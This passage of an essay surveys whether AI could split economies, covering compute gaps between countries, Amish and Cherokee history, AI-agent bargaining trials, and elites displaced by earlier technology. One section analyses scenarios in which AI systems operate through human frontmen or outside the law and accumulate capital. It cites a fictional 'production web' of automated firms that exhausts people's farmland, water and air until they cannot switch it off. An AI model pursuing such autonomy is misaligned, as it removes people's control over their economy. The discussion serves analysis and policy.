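A downloaded model also needs chips and power to run. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Two sites are little guide to how much computing each country has in total. Still, if even China, with its money and engineers, is short of chips, a small poor country has little prospect of running AI on a large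 scale at home. It can rent computing abroad, as most users already do, but a foreign government could cut it off.

Small models are more promising where experts are scarce. UNDP suggests offline AI to help rural clinics decide which patients need care first, and reports that digital tools already bring up-to-date information to about 39 million farmers in Viet Nam. The Council points out that many countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and thinks something similar could happen with AI. But Comin and Mestieri's figures show that a technology can reach most countries quickly, as mobile phones did, and still do less for poor ones.

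### Signs of convergence or divergence

Since nearly every country now has some access to AI, the number of users will become a poor indicator. These would be more useful:

| What to measure | A sign of convergence | A sign of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used per person | Grows faster in poor countries | Grows faster in rich ones, even when most people everywhere use AI |
| The best downloadable models | Trail the leaders by less, or are good enough for most work | Trail by as long or longer while progress speeds up |
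| Service exports from countries such as the Philippines | Shift to better-paid work | Shrink, and nothing replaces them |
| Payments abroad for AI | Local firms earn much of the money back | Rise faster than what local firms gain |
| Income per person | Keeps growing faster in poorer countries | Grows faster in rich countries for a decade or more |

Income is the slowest of these to respond but matters most. The Council notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the last 25 years, so a new divergence would first have to reverse that trend. Suppose a rich country earns ten times as much per person as a poor one, and income per person grows by 2 per cent a year in the rich country and 4 per cent in the poor one. After twenty years, the rich country would earn 6.8 times as much. If AI instead raised growth to 6 per cent in the rich country and 5 per cent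 in the poor one, the rich country would earn about 12 times as much.

In that case the poor country's income is 2.7 times as high after twenty years, compared with 2.2 times without AI. It has fallen further behind but is better off, whereas manufacturing per person in India and China shrank in Bairoch's table. The wider gap could still hurt the poor country, because it would have to bid against much richer countries for whatever stays scarce, including chips and energy, and would find it harder to defend itself against them.

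## Could groups within one society settle into separate economies?

Neighbours within one country can also live in different economies. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, Amish families plough with horses and mules next to farms that use satellite-guided tractors. Technology and way of life divide them more than income does, and the division has lasted for over a century.

### How the Amish choose their machines

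The Amish, a Protestant group, accept some technologies and restrict others. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, sets its own rules, which members must agree on before they take communion, normally twice a year. The sociologist Donald Kraybill found that the Amish judge a device mainly by how it would affect the community. Members may ride in a car but not own one, because car owners could live far apart. Many districts allow a telephone in a shared shed but not in the house, where it might replace visits. Most forbid mains electricity but let workshops run saws on compressed air from a diesel engine.

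The *Amish Population Profile 2026*, from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have at least five children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults, so each couple raises about four new members. At that family size, growth would stop if the share who join fell to roughly 40 per cent. By contrast, the Shakers, a celibate sect that relied on converts and adopted orphans for new members, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today.

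Amish separation depends heavily on the laws of the surrounding country. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who had refused to pay into Social Security, the state pension system. The public outcry helped persuade Congress to exempt self-employed Amish in 1965. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14. In 1982 it refused to exempt an Amish employer from Social Security taxes, and Congress had to change the law again.

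The Amish also need outside customers. When dairies insisted on refrigerated milk tanks in the late 1960s, the Amish in Lancaster County accepted tanks cooled by diesel engines, because otherwise they could not have sold their milk. Fewer than half of the county's Amish households now live mainly from farming, and many sell furniture or building work to outsiders. A growing group that lives off the land also has to keep buying more of it from richer neighbours. The Young Center counts 43 new Amish settlements in the past year and gives affordable farmland as one reason for founding them.

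### The Cherokee removal

The Cherokee kept up with their neighbours' technology but still lost their land. By the late 1820s the Cherokee Nation, in Georgia and nearby states, had its own written language, a constitution, a newspaper, mills and plantations. Georgia wanted the land for cotton and, after 1829, for gold. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but the federal government did not make Georgia comply. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up the land, and the Senate approved it by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the nation's roughly 16,000 people to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died.

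The treaty promised that no state would include their new territory without their consent. From 1898 Congress divided the land they held in common into private plots, and outsiders soon acquired most of them. In 1907 the territory became part of Oklahoma.

Georgia's settlers wanted Cherokee land and had little use for Cherokee labour, so they lost little by driving the Cherokee away. The Amish are white citizens who have mostly bought their land at market prices. Courts have enforced their title to it, and their neighbours gain from trading with them. The outcomes depended more on whether the richer side wanted the group to stay, and on whether anyone would enforce the group's rights if the richer side did not, than on slow adoption of technology, which explains little of the difference.

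### Would better AI create two classes?

A division could also begin with unequal access to AI. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of inequality, which are whether people can use AI agents at all, how good their agents are, and how many agents they can run. They think agents could divide people more than earlier tools did, because a rich user can direct hundreds at once and because agents bargain directly against each other.

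Early evidence on bargaining comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four markets, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair with either model. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. This was a small trial among colleagues, but it suggests that people may not notice when their agent is costing them money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a smaller effect in simulated shopping, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more.

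A steady loss of that size widens the gap between groups only if households with better agents invest what they save. A household that spends $50,000 a year and overpays by 2 per cent loses $1,000 a year. If a household with a better agent invested that $1,000 each year at a 5 per cent return, it would have about $66,000 more after thirty years, which could pay for better agents or schools for its children.

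Current use of AI is uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9 per cent of workers account for more than half of the hours that workers say AI saves them. Savings rise steeply with education and income. But *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which access to AI closed about three quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. These findings are compatible, because AI may narrow gaps among those who use it while the people with most to gain use it least.

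Companies also withhold some AI for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is available only to vetted organisations because its skills in cybersecurity and biology could do harm. When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5, it described the model as the same underlying model as the public one, with safeguards lifted in some areas. That kind of restriction still lets everyone use AI for most ordinary work. Allowing only a few firms to use the best model for any purpose would be far more divisive.

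### What makes a division last?

A division between groups lasts if children stay in their parents' group. Suppose a society has two equally large groups, and 85 per cent of children in each stay, which is the minimum figure for the Amish. A person then has a 67 per cent chance of being in the same group as a given great-grandparent. If only 60 per cent stay, the chance is 50.4 per cent, so ancestry hardly matters.

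By this measure, today's gap in AI use is small, since anyone with a phone can close it in an afternoon. Schooling could widen it. Amish children who stop school at 14 find it harder to leave their community, and children who never learn to direct AI agents might find it equally hard to join the faster economy. Sharp and colleagues expect this skill to matter less as people become able to instruct agents in plain language. A lack of inherited capital would be a stronger barrier if most income came from ownership. Living apart strengthens both barriers, because people who do so mostly marry and hire among themselves.

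Human enhancement could make a division biological, though this is much more speculative. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined families buying genetic improvements for generations, until their descendants could no longer have children with anyone else. Existing methods are far from that. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic scores then available would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, much less than the usual difference between siblings. Better scores would increase the gain, but the selected genes would still spread through the population unless enhanced families married only each other.

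### An economy that stops needing people

The most extreme split would be between people and AI systems. Growiec and colleagues suggest how such a dual economy might begin. Firms under pressure to grow let AI systems decide what to do with the money they earn. The systems might gain legal personhood, act through human frontmen, or operate outside the law. As long as they respect property rights, people and AI systems then accumulate capital side by side.

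AI systems could come to own nearly all capital without taking any from people, by reinvesting more of what they earn. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year, AI systems reinvest all of their earnings, and human owners spend 70 per cent of theirs and reinvest the rest. AI systems that start with 1 per cent of all capital would own half of it after about 70 years. People's wealth would have grown nearly eightfold in that time, but their share would keep falling towards zero.

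Inequality among people could fall even as their share of all income shrinks, because measures of inequality compare people only with each other. In the simple measure used earlier for wages and capital, inequality is 1 when people get 60 per cent of their income from wages and 40 per cent from capital. If AI systems acquired much of the capital and people went back to earning 70 per cent from wages, inequality would fall to 0.85. By then the machine economy could be nine times the size of the human one, leaving people with a tenth of all income. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to rise first, while a few people still own the AI. It would fall later only if people kept earning wages from one another. If machines did the work inside the human economy too, people would live mainly from capital and inequality among them would be higher.

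The picture of a self-contained machine economy comes from a fictional story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). Software that advises managers gradually replaces them, and fully automated companies outcompete the rest. These companies prefer to deal with each other because people are slow. Eventually, firms in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing meet all of each other's needs, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web". At first the web also makes plenty of cheap goods for people, so few object. But it no longer needs human workers or customers, and its companies have no commercial reason to protect them. They slowly use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, and by then people depend on the web too much to switch it off safely.

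Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a market in which AI agents trade with each other must stay connected to the human economy to have any value. They favour weakening the connection, perhaps with a separate currency for agents, so that a crash in the agent market does not spread. Their argument assumes that people decide what the market is for, but in Critch and Russell's story people no longer do. A firmer obstacle to a complete break is that every step in the production loop would have to run without people. No mine or chip factory does so today, and if even one essential task still needed a person, people would have some power over the rest.

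### Could the slower side keep its land?

A machine economy would resemble Georgia's settlers in that it would need land, energy and minerals but not labour. Secure property rights would help the slower-growing side, but might not be enough to protect it. Suppose a family's farm is worth $1 million, earns $50,000 a year and pays 1 per cent of its value in property tax. If demand from data centres pushes up land prices by 6 per cent a year while farm earnings grow by 2 per cent, the tax will rise from a fifth of the farm's earnings to more than its entire earnings within 42 years. The family would have to sell, even if nobody had broken the law. It would be rich, but its children could not buy another farm nearby. American states commonly prevent this by taxing farmland on its value for farming, but they can stop doing so at any time.

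Owning land also does little to protect the water and air it shares with its surroundings. If AI systems grew strong enough to ignore human property rights, as Growiec and colleagues think possible, no tax rule would matter.

Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose confining the machines instead. Under their "Plan A", which Growiec and colleagues describe, countries would restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap how many robots and how much computing power it could build. Companies would bid for permits, and every citizen would receive part of the revenue. This reverses the reservation system by putting the boundary around the faster economy. The plan would have to begin while people could still enforce it, and a country that refused to join could attract the industry that others had restricted.

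### Would people accept the split?

People would probably fight over a split into separate economies long before it was complete. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which people lose control to AI gradually and almost without resistance, particularly those of Atoosa Kasirzadeh and of Jan Kulveit and colleagues (both 2025). He argues that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist such changes.

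Jedlička expects opposing blocs to form. "AI-loyalists" would include staff of AI companies and others whose income depends on AI's growth, while people who had lost work or independence to AI might join a resistance. People could also divide over AI in their personal lives. He cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and predicts that some people will grow attached to AI while others will rebel against anything that seems to limit their freedom.

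Institutions could then make the division hard to undo. A British law of 1846 made one railway gauge the standard for new passenger lines, with some exceptions, but the Great Western Railway had already built on a wider gauge and did not finish converting its track until 1892. Similarly, a town whose schools and clinics ran on AI would find AI hard to give up, and a town that had refused it would find it costly to connect later. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments, mainly in the United States, China and the European Union. Its spread could also vary among American states, and people can move between states much more easily than between countries.

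Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which fear or hope about future AI changes a society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. The idea is a useful correction to scenarios that leave out politics, but it predicts little. Unrest might stop AI, speed it up or strengthen whoever is in power, and he accepts that he has not specified when each mechanism would decide the outcome. He also allows that a gradual loss of control could continue for a long time before a revolt, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI-equipped security forces could contain such a revolt.

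Americans are not yet split into two camps over AI. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey with the polling company Ipsos, found that two thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse, with little difference by income or education. Workers differed more about their own jobs. Among those with a college degree, 46 per cent expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19 per cent of those with a high-school education.

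## What happened to earlier elites when technology removed the basis of their power?

A new technology can also weaken the people who have been running a society. Britain's landowners, Japan's samurai and the cotton planters of the American South had all held power for generations before steamships, rifles and harvesting machines changed how they and other people depended on each other.

### Britain's landowners and cheap grain

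As late as 1876, estates of more than 1,000 acres made up about 80 per cent of the land in Great Britain, according to David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). Rent from tenant farmers paid for country houses, election campaigns and younger sons' careers. Landowners ran the counties as unpaid magistrates, held most seats in the House of Commons until the 1880s, and could reject bills in the House of Lords.

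Steamships and railways then let farmers in the Americas sell wheat to Britain. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, report that transatlantic freight rates fell by about 70 per cent between 1840 and 1914. The New World's share of British wheat imports rose from 17 per cent in 1846 to 95 per cent in 1901. The average price of wheat relative to meat, wool and dairy products was 37 per cent lower between 1871 and 1901 than between 1815 and 1846.

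Heblich and colleagues measured the damage by comparing more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales. Wheat grows best in the drier east and grass in the wetter west. Population followed similar trends in wheat and grass parishes until the 1840s. By 1901, parishes well suited to wheat had lost 18 per cent of their population and 24 per cent of their property values relative to the rest. Part of that gap arose because people who left the wheat districts pushed up land prices where they settled. In a model that isolates the fall in grain prices, rents fell by 10 per cent in the worst-hit places and rose by 10 per cent in others. Farm rents alone fell further, by roughly a quarter on average between the mid-1870s and the mid-1890s, although many owners limited their losses by turning wheat fields into pasture.

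British landowners did little to keep out imported grain. France and Germany raised tariffs, but Britain had repealed its grain tariffs in 1846, before the threat was serious. A reform in 1884 gave the vote to many farm labourers, who bought bread like other voters, so a new tariff would have had few supporters. As rents fell, owners sold land instead, especially after an 1882 act let them sell estates tied up by family settlements. Some married into rich families. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, whose family gave him $2.5 million in American railway shares, which helped pay for repairs at Blenheim Palace.

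They fought harder to keep their political power. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two elections followed, and the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers. In 1911 the Lords gave up their permanent veto by 131 votes to 114.

Cheap grain was only one cause of the landowners' defeat. Elected county councils took over local government from the magistrates in 1889, in the grazing west as well as the wheat-growing east. The Duke of Westminster, whose money came from London property, lost his veto in the House of Lords just as the Norfolk landowners there did. A wider electorate, the secret ballot and industrial fortunes would have weakened landowners even if wheat had stayed expensive. Lower rents mainly left them with less money to resist.

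### Why landed families owned so little industry

Falling rents would have hurt landed families less if more of them had owned factories. They had the money and education to build factories a century earlier, but most industrialists came from the middle class. *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) attributes this to what parents taught their children.

In their model, parents can raise a child to be patient or to enjoy leisure, and they choose whichever suits the child's working life. Suppose a child's lifetime satisfaction is early income plus later income multiplied by a weight for patience. A craftsman's child earns 2 as an apprentice and 10 as a master, while a landowner's heir receives 6 at both ages. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 1 to the craftsman's child's total but only 0.6 to the heir's. The craftsman therefore has more reason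 to teach patience, and the landowner, whose heir will have plenty of free time, has more reason to teach the enjoyment of leisure. This result depends on imperfect financial markets, because apprentices who could easily borrow against their future earnings would have less need to wait.

For centuries, craftsmen's greater patience did not make them rich, because they had few ways to invest. Once factories offered high returns to people who would save and work for years, the families that had learned patience for other reasons were better prepared.

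The theory fits the broad pattern, but nobody can measure how patient eighteenth-century landowners were. Law offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, since an heir who could not sell the estate could not easily invest its value in a cotton mill. Many landowners did invest in opportunities on or under their own land. The Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff, and several great families made fortunes from coal. This suggests they were slower to enter businesses that demanded their daily attention than to profit from new technology in general.

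### Japan's samurai

The samurai were hereditary warriors who, with their families, made up about 6 per cent of Japan's population. They held most government offices, and their lords paid them stipends, usually measured in rice. Their military value depended on years of training, but an army could teach a farmer's son to use a rifle in months.

The men who overthrew the shogun's government in 1868 were mostly samurai, many of low rank. In 1871 they abolished the lords' domains and took over paying the samurai's stipends, and in 1873 they introduced conscription for men of every class. Stipends took up about 30 per cent of government spending, much of it for military service that the government no longer wanted. The government taxed the stipends, then offered some samurai a lump sum in exchange for them, and in August 1876 made the exchange compulsory for all samurai.

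The government made most of the payment in bonds, on terms that favoured the poor. People with the smallest stipends received bonds worth 14 years' income at 7 per cent interest, so the interest replaced 98 per cent of their old stipend. Those with the largest received bonds worth five years' income at 5 per cent, so the interest replaced only a quarter. Altogether the government issued about 174 million yen of bonds to some 313,000 people. The interest came to roughly 11.6 million yen a year, compared with about 17 million for the stipends, so the state saved about a third at once. Inflation increased the saving in real terms, because the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880 and halved what the interest could buy.

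Many samurai were already poor because their domains had cut their stipends. The average holder of the 7 per cent bonds had 415 yen's worth, which paid 29 yen a year, less than half an unskilled labourer's earnings.

In 1877 Saigō Takamori, a hero of the 1868 revolution, led 30,000 to 40,000 rebels from the southern domain of Satsuma. Satsuma's samurai had received unusually good terms, with many of their bonds paying 10 per cent, so money was probably not their main complaint. The government had just forbidden samurai to wear swords, and conscription had taken away their special role as warriors. An army largely of conscripts defeated the rebels in eight months, with help from policemen, many of them former samurai. The war cost about 42 million yen, nearly a quarter of the value of all the bonds. The government borrowed 15 million of this from a bank that former lords had founded with their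 own bonds.

### Do the bonds show that losers can be compensated?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers once they have given up power. The Japanese government did formally keep its promise to former lords and samurai, paying the interest on their bonds and repaying the bonds by 1906. A default would have ruined the new national banks on which the government relied for credit, because the former lords and samurai had used their bonds to supply about three quarters of the banks' capital.

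But most samurai never agreed to a bargain. By 1876 the government had its own army and could set whatever terms it liked. The bonds show that a new government may find it worthwhile to pay the people it has defeated, and the payments may have kept some samurai from joining Saigō's rebellion. We can't infer from this that a promise of bonds would have persuaded the samurai to give up their position while they could still defend it.

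Japan's roughly 270 lords came closer to a voluntary deal. In 1871 they gave up their domains without a fight, kept an income worth a tenth of each domain's revenue, and passed their debts to the government. The threat of force also gave them a reason to agree, since the government had first gathered several thousand troops in Tokyo.

As a group, the samurai soon lost their purpose. Many spent their bonds or lost them in failed businesses, while others became officials, army officers, policemen and teachers, jobs that suited their schooling. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that rare samurai surnames were still over-represented among Japanese doctors, lawyers and scholars in the twenty-first century.

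### Planters and the cotton picker

Cotton planters in the American South depended on their workers in a way that British landowners did not. After the Civil War, tenants and sharecroppers, who paid the landowner with part of the crop, planted and picked the cotton by hand on scattered plots that were hard to supervise. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten bargain in which workers gave faithful service and planters gave help that money could not easily buy. The most valuable help was protection from physical violence (Alston and Ferrie, 1999). The class that planters belonged to kept Black workers' legal rights limited, so those workers needed a powerful white patron.

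Planters opposed federal pensions and relief payments because these would have made workers less dependent on them. The South effectively had one political party, whose long-serving members chaired key committees in Congress. They kept farm workers out of Social Security in 1935, and in 1943 they sharply cut back a federal agency that had been lending to poor tenants and seeking better contracts for them.

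Suppose doing favours for workers costs a planter 50 dollars a year per family but saves him 80 dollars in supervision and in replacing workers who leave. With 100 families, the arrangement is worth 3,000 dollars a year to him, and so is a congressman who protects it. If a machine reduces the number of families he needs to five, the arrangement is worth only 150 dollars. He may then prefer a federal pension, because it moves the cost of supporting old workers to taxpayers.

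International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker in 1948. Heinicke and Grove find that southern customs and institutions did little to slow its spread. Planters had no reason to resist a machine that saved labour and let them keep their land. Alston and Ferrie argue that once planters needed fewer workers, southern politicians stopped blocking welfare programmes, which allowed those of the 1960s to pass.

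The timing is a problem for this argument. In a review published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, the historian J. Morgan Kousser points out that Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before the picker was widespread. Nearly 40 per cent of Black adults in the South were also registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and growing cities gave politicians other people to please. Kousser adds that nobody knows how many workers received the favours or how generous the favours were. If few workers did, planters may have opposed federal aid simply to keep wages low. The picker probably weakened the planters' reasons for opposing federal aid, but there is little direct evidence that it changed votes in Congress.

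### What became of the cotton workers

Millions of workers left the cotton fields, and economists disagree about whether they left for better jobs or because machines replaced them. An earlier study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand-picking to higher factory wages and 21 per cent to machines. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) used better data for 12 states and found that falling demand for workers mattered more. Pay for picking fell by 31 per cent in real terms between 1949 and 1964, but it should have risen if workers had mainly left for better jobs, because farmers would have been short of labour.

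Demand for farm labour fell partly because of machines and partly because the government paid farmers to grow less cotton. In 1958 farmers took 4.9 million acres out of production, equal to 29 per cent of the land planted two years earlier. Heinicke estimates that the mechanical cotton picker alone accounted for at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s. Many people moved to northern cities, where they often faced segregated housing and poor schools. Others stayed nearby without regular work.

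The federal government subsidised and coordinated mechanisation, but proposals to retrain or relocate the displaced workers failed. The workers had lost both their jobs and the patrons who had needed them. Mae Bertha Carter, a Mississippi farm worker, remembered the arrival of the mechanical cotton pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm".

### How elite families recover

The planters belonged to a class that had already survived a much greater loss. Before the Civil War, enslaved people accounted for about half of the South's wealth as their owners counted it, and emancipation eliminated that wealth. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white southern households fell by 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent at the 90th percentile.

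Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used linked census records to follow these families. They compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Since the records often do not show who owned slaves, they first identified likely slaveholders by surnames that were common among slaveholders in the same county. Near the top of the wealth distribution, families with such names were about 40 percentage points more likely to have owned slaves, and had 15 per cent less wealth in 1870, than equally rich families without them. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that slaveholders ended up about 38 per cent poorer than neighbours who had been equally rich but owned no slaves.

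In the 2019 version of the study, slaveholders' sons had caught up with similar men by 1900, and their grandsons had overtaken similar men in education by 1940. The published version (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) reports only that sons "almost entirely recovered" and grandsons caught up.

The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the researchers estimated it from each son's occupation and place of residence. A struggling farmer and a prosperous one in the same county would therefore get the same estimate. The same method did detect the fathers' losses in 1870, however, which makes it less likely that the method produced the sons' apparent recovery. The sons recovered only relative to other southerners. By 1870 even southerners who had probably owned no slaves had at least 50 per cent less wealth than northerners who had once been equally rich, and about a quarter of the regional loss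 was still visible among the sons.

Ager and colleagues think connections best explain the recovery. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less, and relatives helped them move into trade and textile mills. Inherited business skill seems less important, because sons recovered even in towns where the comparison families were merchants and manufacturers. Most planters had also kept their land, and they obtained laws that made it harder for freed people to change employers. Because emancipation came from a war, the study provides evidence about how elites recover, but not about how they respond to new technology.

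China's Communist government redistributed landlords' land around 1950, killed many landlords, and later barred many of their children from good schools and jobs. *Persistence through Revolutions*, a 2020 paper by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, combined county archives with a modern household survey that recorded the class labels officials had given people's grandparents. The revolution levelled incomes and education at first, but by 2010 grandchildren of the old elite earned about 16 per cent more than other people and had 11 per cent more years of schooling. The paper found signs that families had passed on knowledge and attitudes to work, and that kinship networks had survived.

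The survey could reach only families who had survived and stayed in China, so it may overstate how well the old elite recovered. Still, inherited land does not easily explain the 16 per cent advantage, because the state had taken the land away.

### When elites resist, convert their assets or disappear

The political replacement effect gives an elite a motive to resist, but resistance is most likely when the elite can still stop the change and has little that it could use under the new order. Every samurai lost a stipend, but most did not join the 1877 rebellion. Those who did came mainly from a domain that still had weapons, military schools and a famous general. The House of Lords could resist with its veto, and it yielded when the government found a way around it.

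Owners can convert their wealth into another form only if someone buys the old asset, and selling gets harder once everyone expects its decline. Suppose an estate earns £1,000 a year in rent and buyers will pay 30 times the rent, or £30,000. If the rent falls by a quarter, to £750, and buyers will then pay only 20 times the rent, the estate sells for £15,000. An owner who waits to see whether wheat prices recover can therefore lose half the estate's value when the rent has fallen by only a quarter.

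Irish landlords were able to sell their land because the British Treasury provided the money. Under an act of 1903, it lent tenants the price of their farms and gave landlords a 12 per cent bonus for selling. By 1914 most Irish tenants had bought their farms or were buying them. Years of rent strikes had made landlords keener to sell, but it also mattered that they received the full price at the time of sale, so no later Irish government could withhold it. If someone can afford it, paying in advance avoids the risk of a broken promise that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Britain paid its colonial slaveholders 20 million pounds after 1833. In the United States, the enslaved population had a market value of about $2.7 billion in 1860, more than half of a year's national output. Southern slaveholders had also repeatedly rejected proposals for compensation while they still expected to keep their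 position.

Elites disappear as groups much more often than their families fall to the bottom of society. Schooling, contacts and habits are hard to confiscate and useful in many kinds of economy, while a seat in the House of Lords or a samurai's rank has value only while other people recognise it. In China, a landlord's grandchild may earn more than the neighbours but have no say over the village. When the British Parliament removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the Lords in 1999, the Duke of Westminster lost his seat but remained one of the richest people in the country.

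## Which of today's elites would lose influence, and who would gain it?

Schooling and contacts helped samurai and planter families recover after they lost rank or wealth. AI could make schooling worth much less, because it is best at the kinds of work that now require the longest study. Elites whose position depends on scarce skills could then lose influence. AI could also make today's distribution of wealth permanent, because skill is the main way for people without money to overtake people who have it.

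### People at the top in both pay and capital

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American political theorist James Burnham predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. He expected the state to take over industry and hand it to the people who knew how to run it. He considered the Soviet Union the first society ruled by managers and thought Nazi Germany and New Deal America were following.

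Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, credit Burnham with asking who controls production, but think he got the answer wrong, because private property regained its prestige in the 1980s and managers became capitalists themselves. Milanović calls the resulting class "homoploutic", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". Its members are in the top tenth for pay, for income from capital and for total income, and they make up about 3 per cent of Americans. In Mexico the figure is below 1 per cent, because the rich there seldom work for a salary and well-paid doctors and lawyers own too little capital. Berman and Milanovic (2023), in *Homoploutia*, found that 10 per cent of Americans in the top tenth for income from capital were also in the top tenth for pay in 1950, compared with 30 per cent now.

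Having both a salary and investments protects members of this group when the stock market falls or they lose their jobs. *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian translation of the essay, gives their average income from capital as $20,548 a person, or more than $80,000 for a household of four. About 60 per cent of American households receive almost no income from capital.

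AI's effect on this class depends on whether it complements well-paid mental work or replaces it. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Homoploutia*, Milanović and Gilman describe both outcomes without claiming to know which will happen. If AI complements the work, members of the class keep their jobs and can buy shares in the fastest-growing companies. The class would then grow from about a third of the best-paid tenth to a half or two thirds, and pass its position on to its children. If AI replaces the work, their salaries shrink and only their investments remain.

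Losing well-paid work would divide today's upper class, because most members could not preserve their way of life on those investments alone. Suppose a family of four earns $300,000 in salaries and $82,000 from capital. Without the salaries, its income would fall by nearly 80 per cent, and its capital income, growing at 6 per cent a year, would take about 26 years to reach the family's original total income. A family of four in the top 1 per cent of capital owners receives about $400,000 a year from capital alone, so it could lose its salaries and stay rich.

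The evidence on skilled pay is mixed. Leigh describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which AI raised productivity by 15 per cent overall and by around 30 per cent among the less experienced and less skilled. Agents with two months' experience matched colleagues with six. That makes experience less valuable, but few members of any elite do this job. In the American payroll records for 2025, employment fell among beginners in occupations exposed to AI, while older workers kept their jobs. Established professionals there seem to be keeping their position while entry becomes harder for newcomers.

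Milanović and Gilman think the class could no longer claim to deserve its position in either case. If only heirs can join, hard work no longer explains who is at the top, and if education stops raising incomes, owners have no achievement to point to. Bruenig (2026), in *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, also expects AI to undermine the belief that high pay for intellectual skill is fair. But British landowners held power for centuries without claiming to have earned it, so an elite could lose this justification and keep its position. Milanović and Gilman worry more about conflict within the elite. They draw a comparison with the late Roman Republic, where rival oligarchs mobilised the idle urban poor against each other.

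### Mathematicians and the credit for proofs

Few mathematicians are rich or politically powerful, but almost no other profession depends as much on scarce skill for its standing. Mathematicians also have no licensing rules to protect them. Anyone may publish a proof, and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that companies use famous problems as a benchmark when solving them is only a proxy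 for the real goal of understanding.

Mathematicians had already objected to the companies' conduct in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Among other things, they complained that companies use published research without consent and bypass peer review (The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*). Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the declaration, said the companies were using mathematics to attract investment in "a competition to the death" (The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

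They also disagree with the companies about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration reserves authorship for people, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author.

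Universities use credit to decide whom to hire and promote. A company that receives credit gains prestige that would once have gone to a person or a department, and can use that prestige to raise money. Companies also decide which problems their strongest models work on. Like the Nottinghamshire knitters, the mathematicians are probably defending both their position and the quality of the work. They still control appointments, journals and teaching, so they may keep much of their authority over what counts as important mathematics after they lose their lead in proving theorems.

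Other professions may keep their influence longer. A computer can check a formal proof in full, but a client usually can't tell whether legal advice was good until much later, if ever. Clients therefore rely on reputation and licences, which professionals do not lose just because AI is more skilful.

### Would capital matter more than ever?

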